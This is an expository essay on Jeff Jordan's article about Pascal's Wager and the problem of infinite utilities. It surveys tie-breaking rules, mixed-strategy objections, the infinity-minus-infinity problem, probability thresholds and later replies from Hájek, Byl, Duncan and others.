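# Jeff Jordan's "Pascal's Wager and the Problem of Infinite Utilities"

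## Pascal's argument and its infinite payoff

Pascal's Wager is an argument that people have good reason to believe in God whether or not they can find evidence that God exists. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and probability theorist, likened belief to a bet. The believer stakes something finite, the pleasures of a worldly life, for a chance at an eternity of happiness. Pascal thought that anyone who sees a real chance of winning, however slim, should take the bet. The argument comes from a fragment headed "Infinite—nothing" in his notes for the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), which he never finished.

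Jeff Jordan's *Pascal's Wager and the Problem of Infinite Utilities* (*Faith and Philosophy*, January 1993) asks whether the wager survives the problems that an infinite payoff creates for the theory of rational choice it relies on. Jordan grants that such a payoff can leave several acts tied for best, and can leave an act with no calculable value. He argues that the wager stands once its defender adds a rule for breaking ties and a rule that allows very remote possibilities to be ignored. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Paul Saka describes the proposal as a "run-off" in which one first decides on prudential grounds to be religious, then uses evidence to choose a religion.

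### A practical reason for belief

Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes all tried to prove that God exists. Pascal instead gave a reason to think that believing in God would be beneficial. In a later article, *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), Jordan calls this kind of reason prudential and distinguishes it from an epistemic reason, which is a reason to think a proposition is true or likely. Craig Duncan draws the same contrast in his 2008 review of Jordan's book *Pascal's Wager*, but calls reasons based on a belief's good consequences pragmatic.

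Some practical arguments for religion don't depend on whether it is true. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes defends religion because the prospect of an afterlife keeps people moral, a benefit society would get even if there were no afterlife. But Pascal's believer gets the main prize only if God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* (2004) calls arguments like Pascal's "truth-dependent". They supply no evidence that God exists, but they need a probability that he does, because the size of the prize has to be weighed against the chance of getting it.

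An obvious objection is that nobody can believe something just because believing it would be beneficial. Saka gives the example of an offer of $1,000 for believing that the sky is green, which no one could sincerely believe just by wishing to. He replies that few things can be done by decision alone, since a person who decides to go to school still has to wake up, dress and walk there. Pascal had seen the problem too. His imagined interlocutor protests that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe, and Pascal tells him to restrain the passions that stand in the way and to act as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said. The choice is therefore whether to start cultivating belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the wager notes, Pascal meant a way of life that continues until death, since he presumably did not think that God would reward someone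 who wagered only one day a month.

The wager also raises the question of whether benefits may take priority over evidence in deciding what to believe. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Pascal has a partial answer, which is that reason cannot settle whether God exists, so neither choice is contrary to reason. That is a fair defence for someone who finds the evidence evenly balanced. It is a much weaker defence of the version Jordan discusses, which recommends belief at any positive probability, even to people who think the evidence is strongly against God's existence. They would have to let prudence override their evidence. A Pascalian can reply that the advice concerns conduct and leaves their estimate of the probability unchanged, at least at first, though the conduct is meant to change their minds eventually.

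### Expected utility

Decision theorists use the word "utility" for a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson illustrate the calculation with a coin toss in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Heads pays the player $10, tails costs the player $1, and the player values every dollar equally. The expected utility of taking the bet is

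(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5,

while declining it has an expected utility of 0. The player should therefore take the bet. Jordan calls the principle at work here the Expectation rule: where one can assign both probabilities and utilities, one should choose the act with the greatest expected utility.

The rule does not always single out one act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Hájek gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that wins a dollar on heads and loses a dollar on tails. Playing and declining both have an expected utility of 0, so a rational person may do either. With ordinary money such ties are harmless, and adding a cent to the prize would break them.

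Pascal had more or less the same theory. He wrote that a gambler's certain stake should stand to the uncertain gain in the proportion of the chances of gain and loss. Hájek shows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* that this yields the modern formula. Let a gamble pay W with probability q and nothing otherwise, and let f be the fair price of entry. A winner who has paid f is better off by W − f, so Pascal's proportion is

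f / (W − f) = q / (1 − q),

and solving for f gives f = qW, which is the gamble's expected utility. For a $10 prize on a fair coin the fair price is $5.

The $4.50 in Hájek and Jackson's game is the average winnings per toss over a long run of tosses, and nobody who plays once wins that amount. People often justify the Expectation rule by appealing to the long run. The wager has no long run, because each person makes the bet with one life. Jordan concedes in *Pascal's wager revisited* that the law of large numbers, the theorem about long-run averages, therefore doesn't help the Pascalian.

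### The table

Pascal first argued, without using probabilities, that a person who bets on God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise. He then had an opponent object that one may "wager too much", since a person who lives a religious life does give something up if there is no God. In reply, Pascal supposed that the chances are equal and the stake is one life. If the prize were two lives, the expected return would be 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly the stake, and a person might play or not. If it were three lives, the expected return would be 1.5, and refusing would be imprudent. Pascal continued that the real prize is an eternity of happy life, so the chances need not be equal for the bet to be worth taking.

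This last stage is the argument that philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's Wager", and Jordan's name for it is the general expectation version. Its standard table has two acts and two ways the world might be, with p for the probability that God exists:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | f₁ |
| Do not believe | f₂ | f₃ |

The values f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers. If God does not exist, a believer may have spent time on worship for nothing and given up some pleasures that an unbeliever has enjoyed. The most disputable value is f₂, the unbeliever's outcome if God exists. Some commentators make it an infinite punishment. Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect, which gives some support to a finite value.

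Infinite utility, written ∞, is a value greater than every finite value. In Jordan's explanation, salvation has infinite utility because life in heaven never ends and no moment of it is less happy than the moment before. Both conditions are needed. If each year in heaven is worth 1 unit, then N years are worth N units, and the total eventually exceeds any finite number. But if the pleasure wore off, so that the first year was worth 1 unit, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on, the total would never exceed 2, even over an endless life. Ordinary goods do give less pleasure with repetition, which economists call diminishing marginal utility, but the claim is that salvation does not.

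That is a theological claim, and one can dispute it. Perhaps people could appreciate an infinite reward only to a finite degree. The explanation also requires that time pass in heaven, as Jordan observes, so it does not suit believers who think of eternity as timeless. A separate question is whether the axioms of decision theory allow infinite utilities at all. By 1998 Jordan had concluded that they do not.

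### Calculating with ∞

The calculation needs two rules of arithmetic:

- ∞ + r = ∞ for any finite number r, positive or negative.
- ∞ × r = ∞ for any finite number r greater than 0.

Pascal stated a case of the addition rule himself when he wrote that "unity added to infinity adds nothing to it".

Now put some numbers in the finite cells. Let belief in a godless world be worth −10, unbelief in a godless world 100, and unbelief where God exists −100. For someone who thinks God's existence as likely as not, p = 0.5, and the expected utilities are:

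- Believe: (0.5 × ∞) + (0.5 × −10) = ∞ − 5 = ∞
- Do not believe: (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × 100) = 0

For someone who gives God's existence one chance in a million, p = 0.000001, and they are:

- Believe: (0.000001 × ∞) + (0.999999 × −10) = ∞ − 9.99999 = ∞
- Do not believe: (0.000001 × −100) + (0.999999 × 100) = 99.9998

Lowering the probability of God's existence from one half to one in a million raises the expected utility of unbelief from 0 to 99.9998, but belief still comes out ahead because its expected utility is ∞ in both cases. This would not hold for a large finite prize. If salvation were worth 1,000,000, belief would have an expected utility of 499,995 at even odds, but at one chance in a million it would have 1 − 9.99999, or about −9, and the Expectation rule would favour unbelief.

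The argument applies to everyone, including near-certain atheists, except those who give God's existence a probability of exactly zero. By the usual convention ∞ × 0 = 0, so a person certain that there is no God compares only f₁ with f₃, here −10 with 100, and has no reason to believe. Pascal's defenders therefore have to say that such certainty is irrational. This is a substantive premise, since an atheist may think the idea of God contradictory, but it is far weaker than what a theist needs to argue from evidence.

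Treating ∞ this way means that some rules for ordinary numbers no longer hold, specifically those for subtraction. Although 7 − 7 is 0, ∞ − ∞ cannot be 0 or any other finite number. Suppose it were some finite number x. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, (∞ + 1) − ∞ would also be x. But we can rearrange (∞ + 1) − ∞ as (∞ − ∞) + 1, which is x + 1, and no finite number equals itself plus one.

Mathematicians leave ∞ − ∞ undefined because taking infinitely many things from infinitely many things can leave different amounts. If we start with the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, removing all of them leaves nothing, removing every number above 3 leaves three numbers, and removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many. In *Pascal's wager revisited*, Jordan refers readers to his 1993 article for the point that neither subtraction nor division is well defined for infinite cardinals, the numbers that measure the sizes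 of infinite collections.

The table above involves no subtraction of ∞ from ∞, because it contains only one ∞, and no tie, because it contains only two acts. Both conditions can easily fail, and Jordan's article examines what happens when they do. Several acts may each offer some chance of the infinite prize, as Antony Duff had argued in 1986. They then all have infinite expected utility, so the Expectation rule cannot choose between them (decisional indeterminacy). One act may also carry both a chance of infinite reward and a chance of infinite punishment, in which case its expected utility contains ∞ − ∞ and has no defined value (mathematical indeterminacy).

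## Acts that tie at infinity, and Jordan's rule for choosing between them

Suppose one way of life gives a person a 0.5 chance of salvation and another gives a 0.001 chance. Anyone who wanted salvation would choose the first, other things being equal. But 0.5 × ∞ and 0.001 × ∞ are both ∞, so the Expectation rule permits either. Richard Jeffrey raised this difficulty in *The Logic of Decision* (1983), using chances of 0.99 and 0.01. He thought it clear that a person should strongly prefer the 0.99 chance of heaven, although decision theory ranks the two acts as equally good and above all others.

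### Coin tosses and glasses of beer

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, used mixed strategies to develop Duff's argument that other acts tie with wagering for God. In a mixed strategy, a chance device decides which of two acts one performs. A person might toss a fair coin, wager for God if it lands heads and wager against God if it lands tails. For someone who gives God's existence a probability of 0.5, unbelief had an expected utility of 0 on the figures used earlier, so the coin toss has an expected utility of

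(0.5 × ∞) + (0.5 × 0) = ∞.

Rolling a die and wagering only on a six has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright, and so does wagering only if one's lottery ticket wins. An unbeliever who finds religion tiresome could therefore choose the lottery and almost certainly never go to church, yet have the same expected utility as a monk.

An act can have infinite expected utility even without the chance device, because, as Duff observed, no course of action makes it certain that one will not come to believe. Hájek gives the example of going for a beer. If the drinker has one chance in a billion of ending up a believer, and gives God's existence a probability of 0.01, going for a beer has a one in a hundred billion chance of leading to salvation, which is enough to give it infinite expected utility. The same holds for practising devil worship to avoid belief, since the effort might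 fail. Hájek supports this with a principle called regularity, on which a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions, but he doesn't need the principle, because it is enough that people in fact see some chance that they will come to believe.

If every act has infinite expected utility, every decision is as good as every other and there is no point in deliberating. Hájek takes this as a reductio ad absurdum of using ∞ in decision theory. It may also be a problem for people who reject the wager because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who gives only a tiny probability to Pascal's premises still has to multiply that probability by ∞, and so faces the same tie.

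### Tossing the coin again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, tried to defend Pascal without adding anything to the argument. An unbeliever whose coin lands tails faces the same choice again. If tossing the coin was rational the first time, it is rational after each tails. The chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of never getting heads is zero. Monton concludes that since the tosser can see that the process will end in belief, it makes sense to skip the tossing and believe.

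Hájek said in a note that a person who gets tails still has infinite expectation, whatever that person does next. Monton disagrees, and compares the coin toss to a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500, which is worth $50 in expectation before the draw and nothing once it has lost. Monton is right about the ticket, but Hájek's remark is about the person's remaining prospects, which still include some chance of becoming a believer in another way.

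Robertson replied in 2012 that some mixed strategies do not lead to belief in the long run. Suppose the unbeliever rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, wagering for God when a 1 comes up. Each roll has infinite expected utility. The chance of still being an unbeliever is 3/4 after one roll, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three, and it never falls below 1/2. Easwaran and Monton answered that the whole series could fit into an arbitrarily short time, after which the unbeliever would have to start rolling again. They proved that with uncountably many rolls the probability of ending up a believer is 1. They concede that nobody could carry out such a procedure, but they hold that a person should do what an idealised self would end up doing.

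Even if one accepts that idealisation, the defence answers only part of the objection. It assumes that refusing to wager has finite expected utility, so that an unbeliever who gets tails has a reason to toss again. Monton admits that this assumption fails for people who might come to believe without trying. He also describes a plan to remain an unbeliever for 50 years and then believe. The chance of living that long is positive, so the plan has infinite expected utility, and no coin toss during those years changes that.

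### A rule for breaking ties

Jordan concedes that these ties defeat the original wager. According to John Byl's 1994 reply, *On Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities*, Jordan's rule for breaking them is to choose, among acts with infinite expected utility, the one most likely to bring about the infinite payoff.

Under this rule, wagering outright beats every rival mentioned so far. If God's existence has a probability of 0.5, wagering outright gives a 0.5 chance of salvation, the coin toss gives 0.25 and the roll of a six gives about 0.083. Waiting 50 years gives a lower chance than starting now, because one may die first, and going for a beer gives a negligible chance.

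Other philosophers have proposed much the same rule. In a 1994 essay, George Schlesinger advised the wagerer to "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". He also said that where expectations are infinite, one should bet on the most probable outcome. This second version works for a choice between religions, but it does not favor wagering outright over the coin toss, since both are bets on the same God. Mixed strategies require the first version, which matches Jordan's. In *Infinite utility*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) suggested choosing the act with the highest probability of eternal bliss, and said he would definitely prefer a 50% chance of heaven to a 1% chance.

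In *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012), Amanda Askell imagines standing at the gates of heaven before two doors. Door A is certain to lead to heaven, while door B has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading there and otherwise leads to annihilation. She argues that anyone who even slightly prefers door A has to reject the idea that all infinite expectations are equally good.

Hájek finds Schlesinger's principle plausible at first sight but denies that it rescues Pascal. The principle appears nowhere in Pascal's text, so Pascal's own argument remains invalid, and Schlesinger is defending a different argument with an extra premise. The same objection applies to Jordan's rule. It does little damage to Jordan, who has already conceded that the original argument fails, but the new premise needs its own defence. The premise also complicates the choice, because Hájek and Jackson ask whether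 trying to wager, intending to wager or some other act missing from Pascal's table makes wagering for God most probable.

### When the likelier act costs something

Part of the rule has excellent support. One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Few people would reject an act that dominates the alternative, and the comparison doesn't require multiplying by ∞. The table below applies this test to three acts. The first and third differ only in their chance of salvation, while the second involves losing 100 units of ordinary happiness.

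| Act | Value if salvation fails | Chance of −100 or better | Chance of 0 or better | Chance of salvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier, free | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Likelier, costly | −100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Less likely, free | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The more likely, free act dominates the less likely one, so Jordan's rule gives the right answer there. The same is true of Askell's doors. But the more likely, costly act does not dominate the less likely, free one, because it is less likely to yield at least 0. Dominance therefore doesn't settle the choice between those two acts, yet Jordan's rule still requires the costly one.

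Religious life usually involves some sacrifice, so the second comparison is closer to Pascal's. In the earlier figures, if God does not exist, belief is worth −10 and unbelief is worth 100. Someone who gives God's existence one chance in a million has a one-in-a-million chance of getting 100 or better by wagering outright, and a 0.5 chance by tossing the coin. The outright wager therefore does not dominate the toss. With these values, it dominates only for people who think God's existence at least as likely as not. The wager was especially meant to persuade sceptics, but for them it has to rely on the part of the rule that dominance does not support.

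The rule is very demanding. If a pleasant life offers a 0.5 chance of salvation and a life of constant pain offers a 0.500001 chance, the rule requires the life of pain. If every act has infinite expected utility, the rule governs every choice, including everyday ones. A person deciding whether to spend an evening with friends or in prayer would have to pray if that raised the chance of salvation at all. Askell accepts this consequence. She writes that one should wager even if it were like continuous torture, because no finite loss outweighs a higher chance of an infinite reward.

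A Pascalian can say that this is what it means for salvation to be infinitely valuable. This reply is reasonable, but the Expectation rule does not establish it, since the two lives have equal expected utility on that rule. Jordan could limit his own rule to cases of dominance, where it is hard to dispute, but it would then no longer require the sceptic to wager outright.

The rule also leaves some ties unbroken. Byl considers two infinite rewards that are equally probable but differ in how much happiness they provide each day. If each has a probability of 0.1, and one provides 1 unit a day and the other 2, the second is the better bet. But both have infinite expected utility and the same probability, so Jordan's rule does not rank one above the other. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, give a similar example, in which one heaven endlessly repeats a decent meal and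 the other the happiest moment of one's life.

### Changing the value of salvation

Several philosophers have looked for another way to represent an endless reward, one that gives unequal chances of it unequal values, so there is no tie to break.

Byl treats an infinite afterlife as the limit of longer and longer finite ones. If heaven lasts N days and each day is worth 1 unit, the two acts at the start of this section have expected utilities of 0.5N and 0.001N. The first is 500 times the second however large N is, so Byl takes it to be better in the infinite case too. If the act more likely to lead to heaven also has a drawback of 100 units, its expected utility is 0.5N − 100. The other act is then better at 100 days, but at 1,000 days the likelier route to heaven is better by a ratio of 400 to 1, and the ratio approaches 500 as N grows.

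This method also settles the case of the two heavens, where the ratio is 2. It can give a different answer from Jordan's rule. If the better heaven has a probability of 0.1 and the lesser one 0.11, his rule selects the lesser, while the limit method compares 0.2N with 0.11N and selects the better. But like Jordan's rule, it gives no weight to finite losses, because they become negligible compared with a sufficiently long afterlife.

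Hájek considers using the surreal numbers, a system devised by the mathematician John Conway that contains infinite numbers as well as ordinary ones. Conway builds each number from two sets of earlier numbers, and the new number lies between them. The first infinite number, ω, has 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on below it and nothing above it. Ordinary arithmetic works in this system, so half of ω is less than ω. If salvation is worth ω, the person who gives God's existence a probability of 0.5 gets these results on the earlier figures:

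- Wager outright: 0.5ω − 5
- Toss the coin: 0.25ω − 2.5

Wagering outright now has the greater expected utility, so the Expectation rule is enough to choose it. A similar system, the hyperreal numbers, gives the same ordering. But both systems include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. Someone who gave God's existence a probability of 1/ω would value the chance of salvation at 1/ω × ω = 1, and might reasonably decline the wager. Pascal seems to have anticipated this, since he specified "a finite number of chances of loss", which Hájek reads as excluding infinitesimal probabilities.

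In *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), Jordan objects that hyperreal utilities require a nonstandard decision theory and that nobody knows how to measure an infinitesimal probability. He adds that the wager is meant for ordinary people, and advises Pascalians to distrust any version their grocer could not use.

Hájek's own objection is that salvation worth ω would fall far short of the best thing possible. Pascal said that whoever wins the wager wins everything, but ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² exceeds ω by as large a factor as ω exceeds 1. Pascal needs a value that no addition can increase but that falls when multiplied by a probability below 1, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one. He considers the suggestion that humans can enjoy only so much, which would make any further reward useless to them. He answers that one could then ask why God did not give them a greater capacity for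 enjoyment.

Jackson and Rogers reply that this is a problem for Pascal's theology and does not affect the reformulated wager. They are asking whether people have reason to attend to infinite gains and losses, and the answer doesn't depend on whether some greater good is conceivable. Hájek and Jackson report a further argument from Jackson and Rogers. If we must choose between holding that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance of it and holding that salvation is the best thing possible, the first is much more plausible. This seems right as a defence of a wager, though it gives up a belief that Pascal held.

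Bartha (2007), in *Taking stock of infinite value*, argues that a Pascalian can keep both. He replaces the utility of a single outcome with a comparison among three. The relative utility of A and B, measured from a base point Z, is

(U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)).

With ordinary utilities, this formula is a ratio of two gains. If A and B are both infinitely good, it gives ∞/∞, which has no value, so Bartha takes the ratios themselves as basic. Let B be salvation and Z an ordinary life without it. Salvation then scores 1, a 0.5 chance of it scores 0.5 and a 0.001 chance scores 0.001, so the act more likely to bring salvation ranks higher. Salvation with one extra unit of happiness still scores 1, because a finite gain is nothing in proportion to an infinite one. For the same reason, every finite earthly good scores 0, and a person who adopts this scale will still trade a lifetime of such goods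 for the slightest increase in the chance of salvation.

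## Infinite reward against infinite punishment

Ranking chances of salvation does not help with an act that also carries a chance of hell. John Byl reports an example from Jordan's 1993 article in which belief in God can end in three ways. The believer goes to heaven with probability 0.45 − x, has no afterlife with probability 0.55, and goes to hell with probability x. If heaven is worth ∞, hell −∞ and a life with no afterlife some finite value f, the expected utility of belief is

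((0.45 − x) × ∞) + (0.55 × f) + (x × −∞) = ∞ − ∞.

The expected value of belief is mathematically indeterminate. Any x above zero gives the same result, because x × −∞ is −∞ whether x is one in ten or one in a trillion. Without a defined value for belief, neither the Expectation rule nor Jordan's tie-breaking rule can compare it with unbelief.

A believer might end up in hell because the god who exists is a deviant deity, a hypothetical god who punishes believers or rewards unbelievers. This possibility is part of the many-gods objection, the wider complaint that Pascal considered one god when there might be others. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, quotes an early version from the French philosopher Denis Diderot, who remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way. If rival gods merely reward their own followers, their religions tie with one another, but all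 of them still beat unbelief. A deviant deity is a bigger problem for the wager because it upsets the comparison between belief and unbelief.

### Leaving hell out

Jordan solves this by dropping the hell term because the outcome is too remote to consider. The expected utility of belief is then ∞ + 0.55f, which is ∞, so belief is again the better choice.

He argues that people already neglect remote possibilities in ordinary decisions. Every act carries some tiny chance of an infinite loss, so anyone who counted all such chances could never calculate what to do. *Pascal's wager revisited* gives the example of carrying an umbrella. If there is a remote chance that opening an umbrella brings an infinite loss, carrying one has an expected utility of −∞. If there is a remote chance that getting caught in the rain without one does the same, leaving it at home also has an expected utility of −∞,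 but people ignore such chances when they decide whether to take an umbrella.

That is true, but perhaps not because the chances are small. People have no idea whether carrying the umbrella or leaving it is more likely to lead to infinite disaster, so they may reasonably treat the two chances as equal and decide on other grounds. Or they may simply not think in terms of infinite losses. Jordan needs to drop a chance of hell that attaches to belief while keeping the chance of heaven, and neither explanation justifies doing so.

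According to Byl, Jordan concedes that x = 0.01 would be too large to drop. He appeals to Pascal's intended readers, who would have thought the probability that belief leads to hell was far lower. This is fair to Pascal, but it restricts the repaired wager to people who share those readers' outlook. Someone today could reach 0.01 by giving that probability to some religion in which followers of other religions go to hell, without believing in anything as odd as a deviant deity.

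### The threshold

Byl objects that a naturalist, who thinks nothing exists beyond the natural world, can use the same threshold to ignore the possibility that God exists. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A person who gives hell for believers a probability of 1 in 10,000 may ignore it, as Jordan wants. But a person who gives God's existence a probability of one in a million may ignore heaven too, which leaves only earthly values. On the figures used earlier, belief is then worth −10 and unbelief 100. With a threshold, the wager works only for people whose probability for heaven is above it and whose probability for hell for believers is below it, rather than at every positive probability.

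Later writers have mostly used such thresholds against Pascal. Nicholas J. J. Smith proposed in 2014 that every lottery has some positive probability below which an agent may ignore an outcome. Hájek and Jackson treat this principle as a possible way to escape the wager, by rounding the probability of God's existence down to zero. They add that it won't help people who think God's existence is unlikely but not far-fetched, because the probability they assign to it is too high to ignore. Those are the people for whom Jordan's repair might work, but even for them Smith's principle would be too weak, because it permits ignoring an outcome without requiring it. Someone who kept the hell term would still face ∞ − ∞ and would have no obligation to believe.

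Byl's limit method needs no threshold. If heaven and hell last N days, and a day in hell is as bad as a day in heaven is good, the afterlife contributes

(0.45 − x)N − xN = (0.45 − 2x)N

to the expected utility of belief. This grows without limit whenever x is below 0.225, so belief beats any finite alternative. At x = 0.01, the case Jordan gives up, the contribution is 0.43N. The method also works for someone who gives heaven one chance in a million and hell one in ten million, since only the difference between them matters.

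The figure of 0.225 depends on how bad hell is. If each day there is ten times as bad as a day in heaven is good, the contribution is (0.45 − 11x)N, and belief is the better choice only if x is below about 0.041. This is still a much better position than Jordan's, because the Pascalian has to show that heaven is sufficiently more likely than hell, but doesn't have to find a probability below which possibilities stop counting.

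### The St. Petersburg game

Neglecting remote possibilities has an attraction outside religion, because it puts a modest price on a gamble that otherwise seems absurdly valuable. In the St. Petersburg game, which Hájek and Jackson date to 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected value in dollars is

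(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Under the Expectation rule, people should therefore pay any finite sum to play, yet Hájek and Jackson think most would not pay more than $20.

If we ignore every outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000, only nine outcomes remain, because the chance that the first heads comes on the ninth toss is 1 in 512 and the chance that it comes on the tenth is 1 in 1,024. Each remaining outcome contributes $1, so the value of the game falls from infinity to $9.

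The price, however, depends entirely on the threshold. A threshold of 1 in 100 gives $6, and one of 1 in a million gives $19. The threshold of 1 in 1,000 also makes the larger prizes worthless. If the casino paid a billion dollars whenever the first heads came on the tenth toss or later, the game would still be worth $9, even though the neglected outcomes together would give the player a 1 in 512 chance of winning the billion. If they were described as a single outcome, "no heads in the first nine tosses", the player would have to count it because its probability is above the threshold.

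The same difficulty affects the wager. Suppose a reader's 0.01 probability of hell is spread over twenty deviant deities, each with a probability of 0.0005. Each falls below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the reader may ignore all twenty, although Jordan agrees that their combined probability of 0.01 is too large to ignore. An atheist could likewise ignore the probability of God by dividing it among enough Christian denominations. Anyone who defends ignoring small probabilities therefore needs a rule for grouping outcomes as well as a threshold.

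### Byl's criterion for a single bet

Byl offers a different criterion, the most probable average utility, for bets that a person makes only once. Over a long series of bets, an outcome with probability p will most probably occur in about a fraction p of them, so the most probable average is close to the expected utility. In a single bet, each outcome occurs once or not at all, so the criterion rounds probabilities above one half to one and those below one half to zero.

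This approach accounts for the point that the wager has no long run, but it sets the threshold at one half, which excludes most of Pascal's audience. In Jordan's example, heaven's probability is below 0.45 and rounds to zero, as does hell's, while the outcome with no afterlife counts in full. Belief is then worth f, and a person who would enjoy life more as an unbeliever has no reason to change.

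The criterion also fails in simpler cases. Suppose a ticket pays $300, $600 or $900, each with a probability of one third, so that its expected value is $600. Each prize has less than an even chance of coming up, so the criterion rounds all three probabilities to zero and gives the ticket no value. A person who followed it would refuse to pay $1 for a ticket that is certain to pay at least $300. The criterion is plainly worse than expected value as a guide to a single choice, although it is reasonable to doubt that long-run averages should govern such a choice.

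### Giving invented gods no probability

By 1998 Jordan had another way to remove deviant deities. In *Pascal's wager revisited* he rejects the assumption that every logically possible proposition must have a probability above zero. He argues that it is logically possible that a woman named Jones had no parents, but that it would be unreasonable for Jones to give this any probability at all. If a theology seems made up and has only logical possibility in its favour, one may set its probability at zero too. Since 0 × ∞ = 0, it then has no effect on the calculation.

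This improves on a threshold because it excludes gods for lack of evidence, not for having a small probability. A person who gives God one chance in a million because of some slight evidence can't use it to ignore God. But an atheist who sees no credible evidence for God may ask why God should not get zero as well. Hájek and Jackson think such an assignment may be dogmatic, though they note that some possibilities seem to have zero probability, such as a radium atom's decaying at exactly noon. That example depends on there being infinitely many instants at which the atom might decay, so it does not show that a lack of evidence justifies zero.

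Jordan admits that assigning zero probabilities exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by the person's own probabilities but together leave them worse off. Suppose Jones gives a deviant deity probability zero. By her probabilities, a promise to pay someone $100 if that god exists has an expected cost of zero, so she may as well give it away. She can't gain from the deal and will lose $100 if the god exists. Jordan describes the victim of a Dutch book as certain to lose, but a single zero like this one exposes Jones only to a possible loss. He answers the Dutch book objection by saying that a bookmaker would have to be nearly omniscient to exploit her.

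That is a good reply when the stake is money, since nobody is likely to collect on such a bet, but it is less comforting when the stake is infinite. If Jones gives the deviant deity zero probability, she should be willing to take a cent now in exchange for being damned if that god exists. If she hesitates, she probably gives that god a probability above zero.

Jordan also argues that a deviant theology is not a live hypothesis for most people, because they could not adopt it without revising a great many of their other beliefs. Druid theology is his example. He says that if two options have about equal prudential support, a person should choose the one that requires less revision. This may be good advice about which religion to join, but the ∞ − ∞ problem only requires an unbeliever to think there is some chance that the deviant deity exists, not to believe in it.

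### A god who prefers sceptics

Jordan's 2006 book develops the zero-probability reply into what he calls an "ecumenical" use of the wager. As Duncan's 2008 review explains, Jordan excludes invented gods, such as a "sidewalk god" who saves people for not stepping on cracks, and keeps the gods of actual religions. Under this version, a person must still adopt one of those religions, though the wager doesn't determine which.

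The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on the wager give two answers to this ecumenical argument. Infinite rewards might come from a source that rewards people regardless of belief, such as a supreme pleasure machine, or a god might punish people who wager for him. Jordan would presumably give both possibilities probability zero.

Duncan's review raises the harder case of a god who gave people reason and might look favourably on those who use it well and refuse to believe without evidence. Duncan agrees that such a god is not very probable, but he thinks it is about as improbable as a god who offers no decisive evidence and then saves only believers. If he is right, Jordan has no ground for giving one of them zero probability and the other a positive probability.

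In his later chapter on the many-gods objection, Duncan makes the argument more carefully. He supposes that the unsaved cease to exist, so there is no infinite punishment, and belief and unbelief tie at infinite expected utility. He accepts that probabilities should break such a tie, and finds Jordan's tie-breaking rule plausible. Unbelief is therefore safe only if a sceptic-loving god is at least as probable as one who saves only believers, or if nobody can tell which is more probable.

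Duncan argues that nobody can tell. Scripture favours the Christian god, though Duncan considers it extremely weak evidence. He argues that morality counts against any god who excludes people from salvation for their innocent beliefs. The philosopher Philip Quinn had defended such a god by arguing that no finite being deserves an infinite reward, so God wrongs nobody by withholding it. Duncan replies that a teacher who hands out sweets that none of her pupils has earned still acts wrongly if she leaves out the one child with red hair.

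The sceptic-loving god also excludes people, but Duncan thinks this is more excusable because that god rewards people for respecting the evidence. He puts the probability of either god at a small fraction of 1% and concludes that no one can weigh scripture against morality precisely enough to say which god is more probable.

This is a strong reply to the 1998 argument. Any consideration that makes a god even slightly plausible rules out a probability of zero, and Duncan supplies one. His conclusion that the two probabilities can't be ranked is more open to dispute, because it depends on his low estimate of scripture. The wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient, but insufficient evidence can still be much better than extremely weak. A reader who thinks the evidence is that good can reasonably consider the Christian god more probable.

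### The Next Best Thing rule

Jordan's 2006 book also contains an argument that allows the deviant deity to stay. He calls it the Jamesian wager, after the philosopher William James, who defended religious belief partly for its benefits in this life. Duncan, in *Religion and Secular Utility*, sets out the choice as follows, with fₜ and fₙ for the earthly happiness of believers and unbelievers:

| | No god exists | A traditional god exists | A deviant deity exists |
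|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | fₜ | ∞ | −∞ |
| Do not believe | fₙ | −∞ | ∞ |

Both acts have an expected utility of ∞ − ∞. Jordan therefore sets expected utility aside and uses what he calls the Next Best Thing rule, for decisions in which the probabilities are uncertain. An act is rational to choose if its best outcome is at least as good as any rival's best, its worst outcome is at least as good as any rival's worst, and it does better in all other cases. Here both acts have a best outcome of ∞ and a worst of −∞. The choice therefore depends on the case where no god exists, and the rule favors belief if fₜ is greater than fₙ.

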